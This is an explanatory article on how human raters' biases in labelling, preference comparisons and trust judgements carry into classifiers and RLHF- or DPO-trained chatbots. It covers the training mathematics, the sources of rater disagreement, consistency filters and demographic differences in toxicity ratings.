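# How human raters' biases in labelling and trust assessment carry over into AI systems

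## How human judgements become training signals

Rater bias is a systematic leaning in the human judgements that developers use to train or test an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Software that screens online comments for abuse learns what counts as abuse from comments that people have labelled. A chatbot learns much of its manner from people who read two answers to the same question and picked the better one. A fraud detection program in a welfare office may learn from investigators' past decisions about whom to accuse. If those people were biased, because of who they were or because nearly everyone shares the bias, the system can learn that bias and apply it to far more people than any of them judged.

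Several research fields study this, and they call the person who judges an "annotator", "labeller" or "evaluator". "Rater" is the broadest term, and it also covers officials who did not know their decisions would later be used to train a machine.

### Who the raters are

Crowd workers pick up small tasks on an online platform and often do not know which company will use the result. Other raters do similar work for contractors of large technology firms. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of 15 dollars an hour, for 29 paid hours a week, among the 160 US data workers surveyed. Of these respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. A stored label rarely shows whether the rater was hurried. The survey's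 percentages are rough, since the sample was small and a trade union, the Communications Workers of America, ran it with an advocacy group.

The better-paid end of the trade has grown quickly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that OpenAI used about 40 contractors to produce the training judgements for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for such work, now has a network of more than five million experts and a valuation of 20 billion dollars, according to its chief executive (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Far fewer are at work at any one time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) gives a figure of 30,000 a day, while beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable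 gig economy* gives about 30,000 a week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that specialists can earn 150 dollars an hour or more. That is at least ten times the median in the union's survey.

These specialists do more than choose the better answer. AI companies hire journalists, for instance, to judge whether text is clear, accurate and well structured, as the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes. Professionals in many fields also write detailed criteria for a job well done, which developers use to grade a model's work. Each criterion is a human judgement that a professional makes once and the developer applies many times.

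Other people produce labels without being hired as raters. When a caseworker opens a fraud inquiry, a judge refuses bail or a loan officer turns down an applicant, the decision is recorded, and a developer may later use such records as labels, even though the officials had no rating instructions. Chatbot users also act as raters when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two drafts. They know what they wanted from their question, whereas Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor who sees only the prompt (the text that a user submits) could misread the user's intention. However, only some users click, and a click doesn't record the user's reason.

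### What they judge

A label is a rater's recorded judgement of one item, such as "toxic" for a comment or "fraud" for a benefit claim. It may be a yes or no, or a point on a scale. The InstructGPT contractors rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7, then ticked boxes to record, for example, whether it gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. Early on, they also had to say whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would eventually use the text.

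In a preference comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. People often find this easier than writing an ideal answer themselves, and it needs no agreed rating scale. However, the data records which answer the rater chose, but not how strongly they preferred it or why. Researchers also dispute whether every such choice expresses a real preference.

A trust assessment is a judgement of how far a person, a source or an answer can be relied on. It can take the form of a label or a comparison. One of the InstructGPT boxes, "hallucination", is a modest example, since the rater had to decide whether the model had made something up. Raters can do this when they have the source text next to the answer. It is much harder to decide whether a medical claim is sound or a stranger's application is honest, and raters then have to rely on whatever signs of reliability they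 can see.

The wording of the task matters for all of these. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts asking raters whether most people would find a text offensive with asking whether a system should be able to produce it. Raters answering the first question provide evidence about other people's views, while those answering the second help decide what the system should produce. The "offensive" columns in two datasets can therefore contain answers to different questions.

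### From labels to decisions

Suppose a developer wants a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to detect toxic comments, and has a large set of comments labelled by raters. For each comment, the model computes a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that raters would call the comment toxic. The training procedure compares the score with the label and calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label, where "correct" means only that it is the label the raters gave. If the label is "toxic", a score of 0.3 gives a penalty of 1.20, and a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the dataset. The model can learn to use any pattern in the text that helps predict the label, whether it is an insult, a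 topic or a way of spelling.

A score does not yet do anything to anybody. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts, for example by hiding the comment. Take an invented test set of 1,000 comments, of which raters labelled 100 toxic and 900 harmless, and try two thresholds on the same classifier:

| Threshold | Toxic comments flagged (of 100) | Harmless comments flagged (of 900) | False positive rate |
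|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 55 | 9 | 1% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items, or innocent people, that a system wrongly flags. At the lower threshold it is 45 out of 900, or 5%. It is easily confused with the share of flagged items that are harmless, which is 45 out of 125, or 36%. At the higher threshold, the system wrongly flags 36 fewer harmless comments but misses 25 more toxic ones. The model is the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the operator's choice of threshold.

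An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose a classifier is tested on 900 harmless comments, 700 from one group of writers and 200 from another. If it wrongly flags 3% of the larger group's comments and 12% of the smaller group's, that makes 21 and 24 errors, or 5% overall. Errors in the labels can also distort the rate. If raters wrongly labelled a harmless comment toxic and the classifier flags it, the flag counts as correct. A developer who tests a system against labels from the same raters who trained it will therefore not see the mistakes those raters made consistently.

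### From comparisons to a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers then adapt it in post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three methods. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow requests. Preference training moves it towards answers that raters prefer. The newest method is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming, where automatic checks largely replace human raters. Lambert associates preference training mostly with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Raters also have the most room to differ in these areas.

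The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins with people comparing answers. The InstructGPT team showed its contractors between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked them to rank the answers. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The dataset for this step covered about 33,000 prompts.

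To learn from such choices a developer needs an assumption about how they come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows. Every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards:

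$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, which rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

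The reward in this formula depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who the rater is. A 73% preference for answer 1 could mean that everyone slightly favours it, with some wavering from one occasion to the next, or that 73% of raters firmly favour it and 27% firmly reject it. Both cases produce the same difference in reward.

The reward model is a second neural network that estimates these hidden rewards. Developers usually make it from a copy of the language model, altered so that it puts out a single number instead of text. Training works much as it does for a classifier, with the penalty

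$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the answer that the rater chose and y_l the one that lost. Say the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.7. It then gives the rater's actual choice a probability of 38%, for a penalty of 0.97. If training moves the scores to 1.5 and 0.3, the probability rises to 77% and the penalty drops to 0.26.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human choices by splitting their contractors into five groups, training models on four groups at a time and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models did about as well as one could reasonably expect. However, all the contractors had passed the same screening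 test, and the experiment did not measure how well the models would predict the choices of a wider public.

In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The InstructGPT team used some 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. The reward model stands in for the raters from this point on, and it is reliable only for answers that resemble those the raters saw. Developers therefore hold the new model close to the old one. Writing π for the new model and π_ref for the old one, the training maximises

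$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first part is the average reward. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the old model's, and is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving, so the smaller it is, the further the new model can move from the old one to increase its reward.

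Rafailov and colleagues show that the exact solution to this problem is a new model that multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The result depends heavily on β. Suppose the old model produces two possible answers equally often, and their rewards differ by 1, so that raters prefer the higher-reward answer 73% of the time. With β at 1, the new model also gives that answer 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, the share rises to 88%. With β at 0.1, it exceeds 99.9%, so the model almost never gives the answer that raters preferred 27% of the time. Real training only approximates the exact solution, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

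Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round, so that it expresses the reward through the two language models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, leaving a penalty that a developer can compute directly from the comparisons and the two models. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO does not generate and score new answers during training, so it is simpler to run and takes less computation. However, it still assumes a single hidden reward for all raters, and it keeps β.

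DPO is now common among models with published weights. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes using it and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the earlier models that did. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, reports training on between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers, depending on the version. Performance rose up to a certain point, and further tuning then made it worse.

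### From one judgement to one user

Coyne breaks the simplest form of RLHF into four steps: raters rank answers, designers combine the rankings, the result trains a reward model, and the reward model adjusts the language model. Tracing a bias from a rater to the person it affects also requires following it into the language model's output and then into how a user is treated.

Aggregation turns several raters' judgements into a single training signal. If three of five raters call a comment toxic, a majority vote stores "toxic" and discards the two dissenting judgements, while an average stores 0.6, which reflects some of the disagreement. In preference training, there may be no vote because only one rater saw each pair of responses. Training then aggregates the judgements by fitting one reward function to all the raters' choices.

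The system produces a score or a piece of text, and its effect on a user depends partly on how the operator uses it. One platform may delete any comment that scores above 0.7, while another may send it to a moderator for review. A welfare office can use a fraud score to stop a payment or to decide which file a caseworker opens next. A chatbot's answer affects the user directly, and two people who word the same question differently may receive answers of different quality.

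## What counts as rater bias

When three of five raters call a comment toxic and two don't, the stored votes don't show why the raters disagreed. One rater may have clicked the wrong button, while another may know something about the writer's community that the others do not. A developer correcting for bias has to tell such cases apart, because a method that removes careless labels can also remove informed ones.

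### Six reasons why labels differ

A random slip is a label that the same rater would probably not give again. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true the first time and false the second. Tiredness or distraction can cause this.

When the truth can be checked, an error is systematic if the rater repeats it. In one example, a rater who lacks medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false both times they rate it.

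A legitimate difference of viewpoint is just as stable, but no fact settles it. One rater finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive every time they see it, while another never does. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels. She avoided "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be valid. These differences need not follow social group lines. *Who and What?* (2026) traces much of the variation to how individual raters react to particular items, rather than to rater characteristics alone.

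A non-attitude is a response from a rater who has no stable opinion on the question but has to choose an answer. A closely related problem is the constructed preference, which the rater forms only while answering, from whatever happens to stand out, so the choice can change with the wording or the day.

Raters can also read the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each rater may be consistent and still be judging a different quality from the others.

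The sixth source is the client. If the client's guidelines require raters to label every use of a certain word as hateful, a rater who follows them records the client's view, whatever the rater thinks of the post.

| Source of the difference | If the same rater answers again | If the developer adds raters |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Usually disappears | Cancels out |
| Systematic error | Returns | Remains if most raters share it |
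| Difference of viewpoint | Returns | Result settles on the typical view in that pool of raters |
| Non-attitude or constructed preference | Answer often changes | Cancels out only if nothing pushes the answers one way |
| Different reading of a word | Returns | Result mixes answers to different questions |
| Client's instructions | Returns while the guidelines stand | Result moves closer to the guidelines |

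Rater bias is a systematic leaning, so random slips don't count, although they make the labels less accurate. The other five can all make labels lean away from a standard, which depends on the task. For factual questions, the standard is the truth. For matters of opinion, it is the range of views among the people the system is supposed to serve. When raters are given written guidelines, the standard is those guidelines, and any bias in them is the client's.

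Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that machine learning researchers often confuse two meanings of "bias". The statistical meaning is distance from the correct or average value, and the social meaning is prejudice against a group. A rater whose labels lie far from the average is statistically biased if the average counts as the truth, but is not necessarily prejudiced.

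### Two hard cases

Suppose a member of a minority greets a friend online with a word that is a slur when outsiders use it. Four raters from outside the group label the post offensive, and one from inside labels it harmless. The insider is the statistical outlier, but Fleisig and colleagues argue that in such cases a rater from the affected community may know more about the context, so the average label may be the prejudiced one.

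Whether the outsiders were biased depends on what the raters were asked to do. If they were asked to judge whether the writer meant to insult anybody, the question has a correct answer, and the four outsiders made the same systematic error. If they were asked to report their own reactions, nobody made an error, and bias arises only when the developer treats the outsiders' reaction as everybody's. If the client's rules ban the word in every use, "offensive" is the correct label, the insider has departed from the instructions, and any complaint should go to whoever wrote the rule.

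In the other case, a rater prefers a warm, courteous chatbot answer that contains a factual mistake to a curt answer that is correct. A rater who missed the mistake has made an error, and if pleasant wording regularly hides mistakes from most raters, the error is systematic and shared. A rater who saw the mistake but thought it trivial has weighed accuracy against tone, which is a difference of viewpoint or of what "better" means. A third rater might choose the polite answer now and the curt one next week. All three choices produce the same record, a single preference for the polite answer. A separate question about factual accuracy, like the "hallucination" box that the InstructGPT contractors ticked, would show whether a rater noticed the mistake.

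### The case for averaging

Developers have long treated disagreement as noise. The argument for doing so is better than its critics sometimes allow, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Each item has one correct label.
2. Every rater forms a judgement about that label and understands the question in the same way.
3. Raters' errors are independent of one another and do not lean in a common direction.
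4. Where "correct" means what the public thinks, the raters are a fair sample of the public.

It follows that disagreement is error, and that the average or majority label gets closer to the correct one as the developer adds raters. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority vote of five raters is right 84% of the time, and the majority vote of 21 raters is right 97%.

Raters disagree even on tasks that look factual, which challenges the assumption that each item has one correct label. Fleisig and colleagues cite image labelling, where people in different regions use different names for the same object and raters differ on whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". A clearer question would resolve the disagreement about the bird, but people who fully understand a question about offensiveness may still disagree on the answer.

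The assumption that all raters judge the same thing is false when some have no real opinion (non-attitudes) or when they interpret "helpful" differently. It is then unclear what the average of their ratings measures.

Raters' errors are not independent when an item misleads most people in the same way. If each rater is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five raters is right 32% of the time and a majority vote of 21 is right 17% of the time, so adding raters makes the result worse. In preference training, votes alone cannot separate an answer's quality from a feature that nearly all raters happen to like.

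On fair sampling, Fleisig and colleagues note that US workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowd-work platform, are younger and more often white than the US population. Platforms also often don't limit how many items one person can label, so a few raters can dominate a dataset.

The argument therefore holds for tasks such as reading handwritten digits or recognising common objects, and for comparisons in which one answer is plainly better, but not for judging toxicity, political neutrality or much of what developers mean by harm. For tasks in between, Chew and colleagues propose a statistical test of where the disagreement comes from. If most of it comes from a few items that confuse everybody, a model with one shared truth is reasonable. If it comes from stable differences between raters, or from pairs of raters who regularly accept each other's reasoning, a model with several truths fits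 better.

They also analysed a dataset in which four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, then reviewed their own and each other's labels two months later. When the team counted departures from the consensus as errors, errors varied more between items than between raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they instead counted labels that a rater later rejected as their own mistakes, errors hardly varied between items (0.05) but varied a great deal between raters (1.19). The same labels can therefore look like shared difficulty or individual unreliability, depending on what counts as the truth, although four raters are too few for a firm estimate of how much raters vary.

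### Passing states that many raters share

Tiredness normally counts as a source of random error. But if many raters work long shifts on distressing material, tiredness could push their choices in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

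Their arithmetic is simple. Let p₀ be the probability that raters in a normal state prefer one answer to another, f the share of comparisons that raters make under strain, and δ the change in probability that strain causes. The training data then contains a preference of

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

When p₀ is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the preference becomes 53%, and adding raters who work under the same conditions does not bring it back to 50%. Shared conditions also reduce how much information a large workforce provides. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

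These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters. The paper contains a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, a related job. The pilot would only test whether the proposed measures of emotional style work on three versions of one published model. Testing the most direct prediction, that raters' preferences drift as their exposure grows, requires records that only AI companies and their contractors hold. Rater-state bias is plausible but so far only a proposal, which a company with those records could check fairly cheaply.

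### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 about 12,000 with three to five. After setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these disagreements and sorted the likely causes into ten categories in four classes:

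| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
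| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one disagreement can have several causes. Errors in the answers play a part in at most a quarter of cases, which suggests that disagreement is not mostly noise. Yet the common reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested treated it as noise, favouring one answer about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed.

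The researchers inferred the causes without asking the raters. Three of them classified the same examples independently and reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). The "errors" class includes raters who missed a mistake and raters who saw it and did not mind, so it doesn't show which happened in the case of the polite but wrong answer. A disagreement about length could reflect settled tastes or choices made on the spot, and researchers could tell which only by repeating the question.

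In *Position*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that preference datasets should preserve variation between raters as a value in itself, because it carries the plurality of human values into the system. Ghafouri and colleagues object that much work of this kind assumes that the recorded answers are preferences.

### Whether raters hold the preferences they record

Their objection draws on survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this to preference data and sort raters' responses into four types. A non-attitude carries no information about values, so the developer should drop it or give it less weight. A constructed preference carries a little, and the developer should ask a better question. If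 the response is a measurement artefact, such as a high score from somebody who misunderstood the task, the developer should fix the procedure. Only a genuine preference is a sound basis for training, although it may also be half formed.

Four consistency tests have been proposed to separate the types. The developer can repeat an item after some time, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two answers, or check whether a rater takes a coherent position across items on the same theme. A rater who always reads "helpful" in an unusual way would pass all four.

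The team applied the repetition test to PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They looked for cases where one person had scored an identical prompt and answer, from the same model, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a rater could see as balanced or evasive. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

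The team only looked at inconsistent ratings, so these figures do not show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular, because the coders classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes after asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content. A rater who gives a greeting 50 because it is unremarkable, and later 100 because nothing is wrong with it, may just have changed how they use the scale.

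Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of rewording using the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 US raters each scored 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. The prompts in the worst pair asked in different technical terms how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. The average scores for that pair were 80 and 65, so averaging across raters did not remove the effect of the wording.

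It is unclear how common inconsistency is overall. For near-identical items in PRISM, the paper gives a rate of 20% in one place and 55% in another, at the same similarity threshold. Its 36% rate for PluriHarms includes four pairs of prompts that differed in harm, which a careful rater should score differently. Inattention could explain some of the rest, although the paper reports that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks.

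Preference comparisons were similarly unstable in a small test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same side 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%).

### What a consistency filter removes

In their best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts the average rating by about 13 points out of 100. The paper's appendix supports a smaller effect.

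The 13.19 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half of that, or 6.6 points. To count flipped labels, the team repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, drawing only consistent raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only inconsistent raters changed it for 11 prompts. The headline figure of 18.7%, or 28 prompts, seems to add these two results, although they come from opposite filters.

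It is also doubtful that this filter removes non-attitudes. It measures how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as child harm, compared with random sets of prompts scored by the same person, and does not use repeated items. But Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from harmless to clearly dangerous. A rater who carefully separates mild from serious requests within a theme can therefore look inconsistent, while one who scores the whole theme close to 100 looks reliable. This may help explain why more inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). The filter removes many of the permissive raters, even though permissive scores were valid answers because the instructions told raters to rely on their own values.

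Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, so filtering out lenient raters might also reduce these groups' share of the raters. The link is weak, though, because raters' traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency among 97 raters. That makes a large demographic effect unlikely in this dataset, but the sample is too small to rule out harm to a small minority. The evidence that filtering removes a viewpoint is much stronger than the evidence that it removes a social group.

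Filtering raters by their consistency on repeated items would be safer, because strict and lenient raters can both pass. The paper estimates that repeating 5% of the items would add 250 dollars to a 5,000-dollar labelling job. It leaves open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

### Asking for the rater's view or the client's

A client can also prevent much disagreement by telling raters which view to apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive instructions, under which raters give their own view, from prescriptive ones, under which they apply a single view set out in guidelines. Descriptive instructions suit a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful, while prescriptive ones suit a platform that needs a classifier to enforce its content policy.

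One experiment split 60 raters into three groups of 20 to label 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines, and the third answered the same question with only a short definition. Average agreement between raters was 74% in the first group (a kappa of 0.20), 94% in the second (0.78) and 73% in the third (0.15). Asking about criteria did not increase agreement by itself. Raters without detailed guidelines seem to have fallen back on their own views, so a dataset labelled using a brief definition of "toxic" probably contains a mixture of opinions, even if the labels are presented as applying one standard.

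Averaging labels is much easier to justify when raters have prescriptive instructions, because the guidelines define a correct label and any departure from them is a mistake. But high agreement shows only that raters applied the rules in the same way. If the rules treat a group's ordinary speech as abuse, 20 raters can agree on an unfair label. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) similarly warns that higher agreement in AI-assisted labelling may reflect either less arbitrary noise or the loss of real differences between raters.

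Descriptive instructions preserve the range of raters' views, but a researcher who sees two different labels cannot tell whether the raters sincerely disagree or one of them made a mistake. Röttger and colleagues also acknowledge that a representative picture of opinion may take dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. Most datasets have far fewer.

Guidelines also don't completely remove the rater's own judgement, because they always leave gaps and raters may think about the consequences of a label. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code forbade. Raters also rarely record which rule they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) addresses this by having them note the relevant guideline with each label. Without that note, an auditor who finds a questionable "hateful"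 label cannot tell whether it came from the client's policy or from the rater.

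## How ratings differ between groups of people

When developers ask raters for their own views, the labels depend partly on who answers. A group difference is a systematic gap between the average ratings that two social groups give to the same items. To measure one, researchers record each rater's gender, age, race or education and have people from several groups rate the same texts. Some also ask about raters' beliefs, which can predict the ratings better than these traits do.

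### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked US crowd workers how offensive and how racist they found three kinds of social media post. Anti-Black posts expressed prejudice, sometimes indirectly, as in a complaint that there is no white history month. Posts in African American English (AAE) used a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own regular grammar. Vulgar posts contained swear words that did not refer to anyone's identity, as in a post swearing about mosquito bites. The team also measured seven of the workers' attitudes, including racist beliefs, traditionalism and the belief that hate speech does harm.

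In the first study, 641 raters judged the same 15 posts, five of each kind. The table shows correlations between raters' characteristics and their ratings. "None" means the correlation was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it.

| Characteristic of the rater | Anti-Black posts: offensive | AAE posts: racist | Vulgar posts: offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 0.09 | None |
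| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | None | None |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | None | 0.25 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |

Raters' racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive they found the anti-Black posts, their politics for 14%, and their race for only about 1%. These percentages are squared correlations. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters 3.59. The two groups' ratings of the AAE posts did not differ significantly, although the researchers had expected white raters to be harsher.

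The link with racist beliefs arises partly because the questionnaire and the posts overlap. The questionnaire asked whether discrimination is still a problem in the United States, and one of the five anti-Black posts played down anti-Black racism. A rater who agrees with that post is unlikely to call it racist. The raters also filled in the questionnaire after judging the posts, which may have influenced their answers.

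The second study was closer to ordinary labelling, with 173 people rating 571 posts and six raters per post. Raters with stronger racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less racist, but conservative politics was no longer linked to these ratings. Conservative raters found AAE posts more offensive and more racist. But these posts could also contain swearing or slurs, so some raters may have objected to the vulgarity and not the dialect. Neither the raters' race nor their gender had a significant effect on ratings of any kind of post. With only about 35 Black raters, the study could easily have missed a modest racial difference.

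Ratings differed far more between kinds of post than between groups of raters. In the first study, anti-Black posts scored 2.4 to 3.6 standard deviations above the other two kinds, while Black and white raters differed by 0.3 standard deviations.

Sap and colleagues also ran the 571 posts through Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector, and compared its scores with the ratings of different groups. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). For AAE posts, the scores were slightly closer to white raters' racism ratings than to Black raters'. Both differences fell just short of statistical significance, and the team made 80 such comparisons, so a few would look notable by chance.

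The researchers conclude that Perspective seems to underestimate anti-Black toxicity much as raters with racist beliefs do. But a correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the posts, so it can't show that Perspective's scores are too low. Raters who call nearly every anti-Black post racist also give scores that vary little, which tends to weaken any correlation with a detector's scores. The case study, which the researchers describe as a pilot, can't show what the people who labelled Perspective's training data believed.

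### Offensiveness and politeness

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited raters who matched the US population in sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, includes 1,500 Reddit comments that 262 people rated for offensiveness and 3,718 work emails that 506 people rated for politeness. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, and each person rated about 50 texts. The table gives some of the gaps they estimated, in points on the scale, after allowing for the text and the rater's other characteristics:

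| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Black against Asian raters | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| White against Asian raters | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Hispanic or Latino against Asian raters | −0.41 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Ages 60–64 against the youngest group | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| College degree against high school | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.15 |

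Most of these gaps are a small fraction of a point. Black raters found the same comment about 0.29 points more offensive than white raters did, close to the gap in the first toxicity study. They also found the same email more polite, so they were not simply rating everything more harshly. Education affected politeness ratings but had no clear effect on offensiveness ratings.

The comments' original labels, from an older dataset, had a correlation of 0.66 with the average white rating but only about 0.4 with the average Black or Asian rating. Pei and Jurgens also suggest that white raters probably produced those labels. A simpler explanation is sample size, because each comment in a representative sample gets roughly six white ratings and one Black rating, and an average of six is much less noisy than a single rating. At POPQUORN's overall level of agreement, going from six ratings to one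 would by itself lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

### Separating the group, the individual and the item

A rating reflects the rater's group, the rater as an individual and the text. A mixed-effects regression estimates these contributions together. In its simplest form, the rating that person i gives to text j is

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \mu + \beta g_i + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

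Here μ is the average rating in a comparison group. The variable g_i is 1 if the rater belongs to the other group and 0 if not, so β is the difference between the two groups' average ratings. The term u_i is how much higher or lower the rater tends to rate than others in the same group. The term v_j is how much higher or lower a text tends to be rated than other texts, since some comments offend nearly everybody. The term ε_ij is the remaining variation, including slips and a person's particular reaction to a text.

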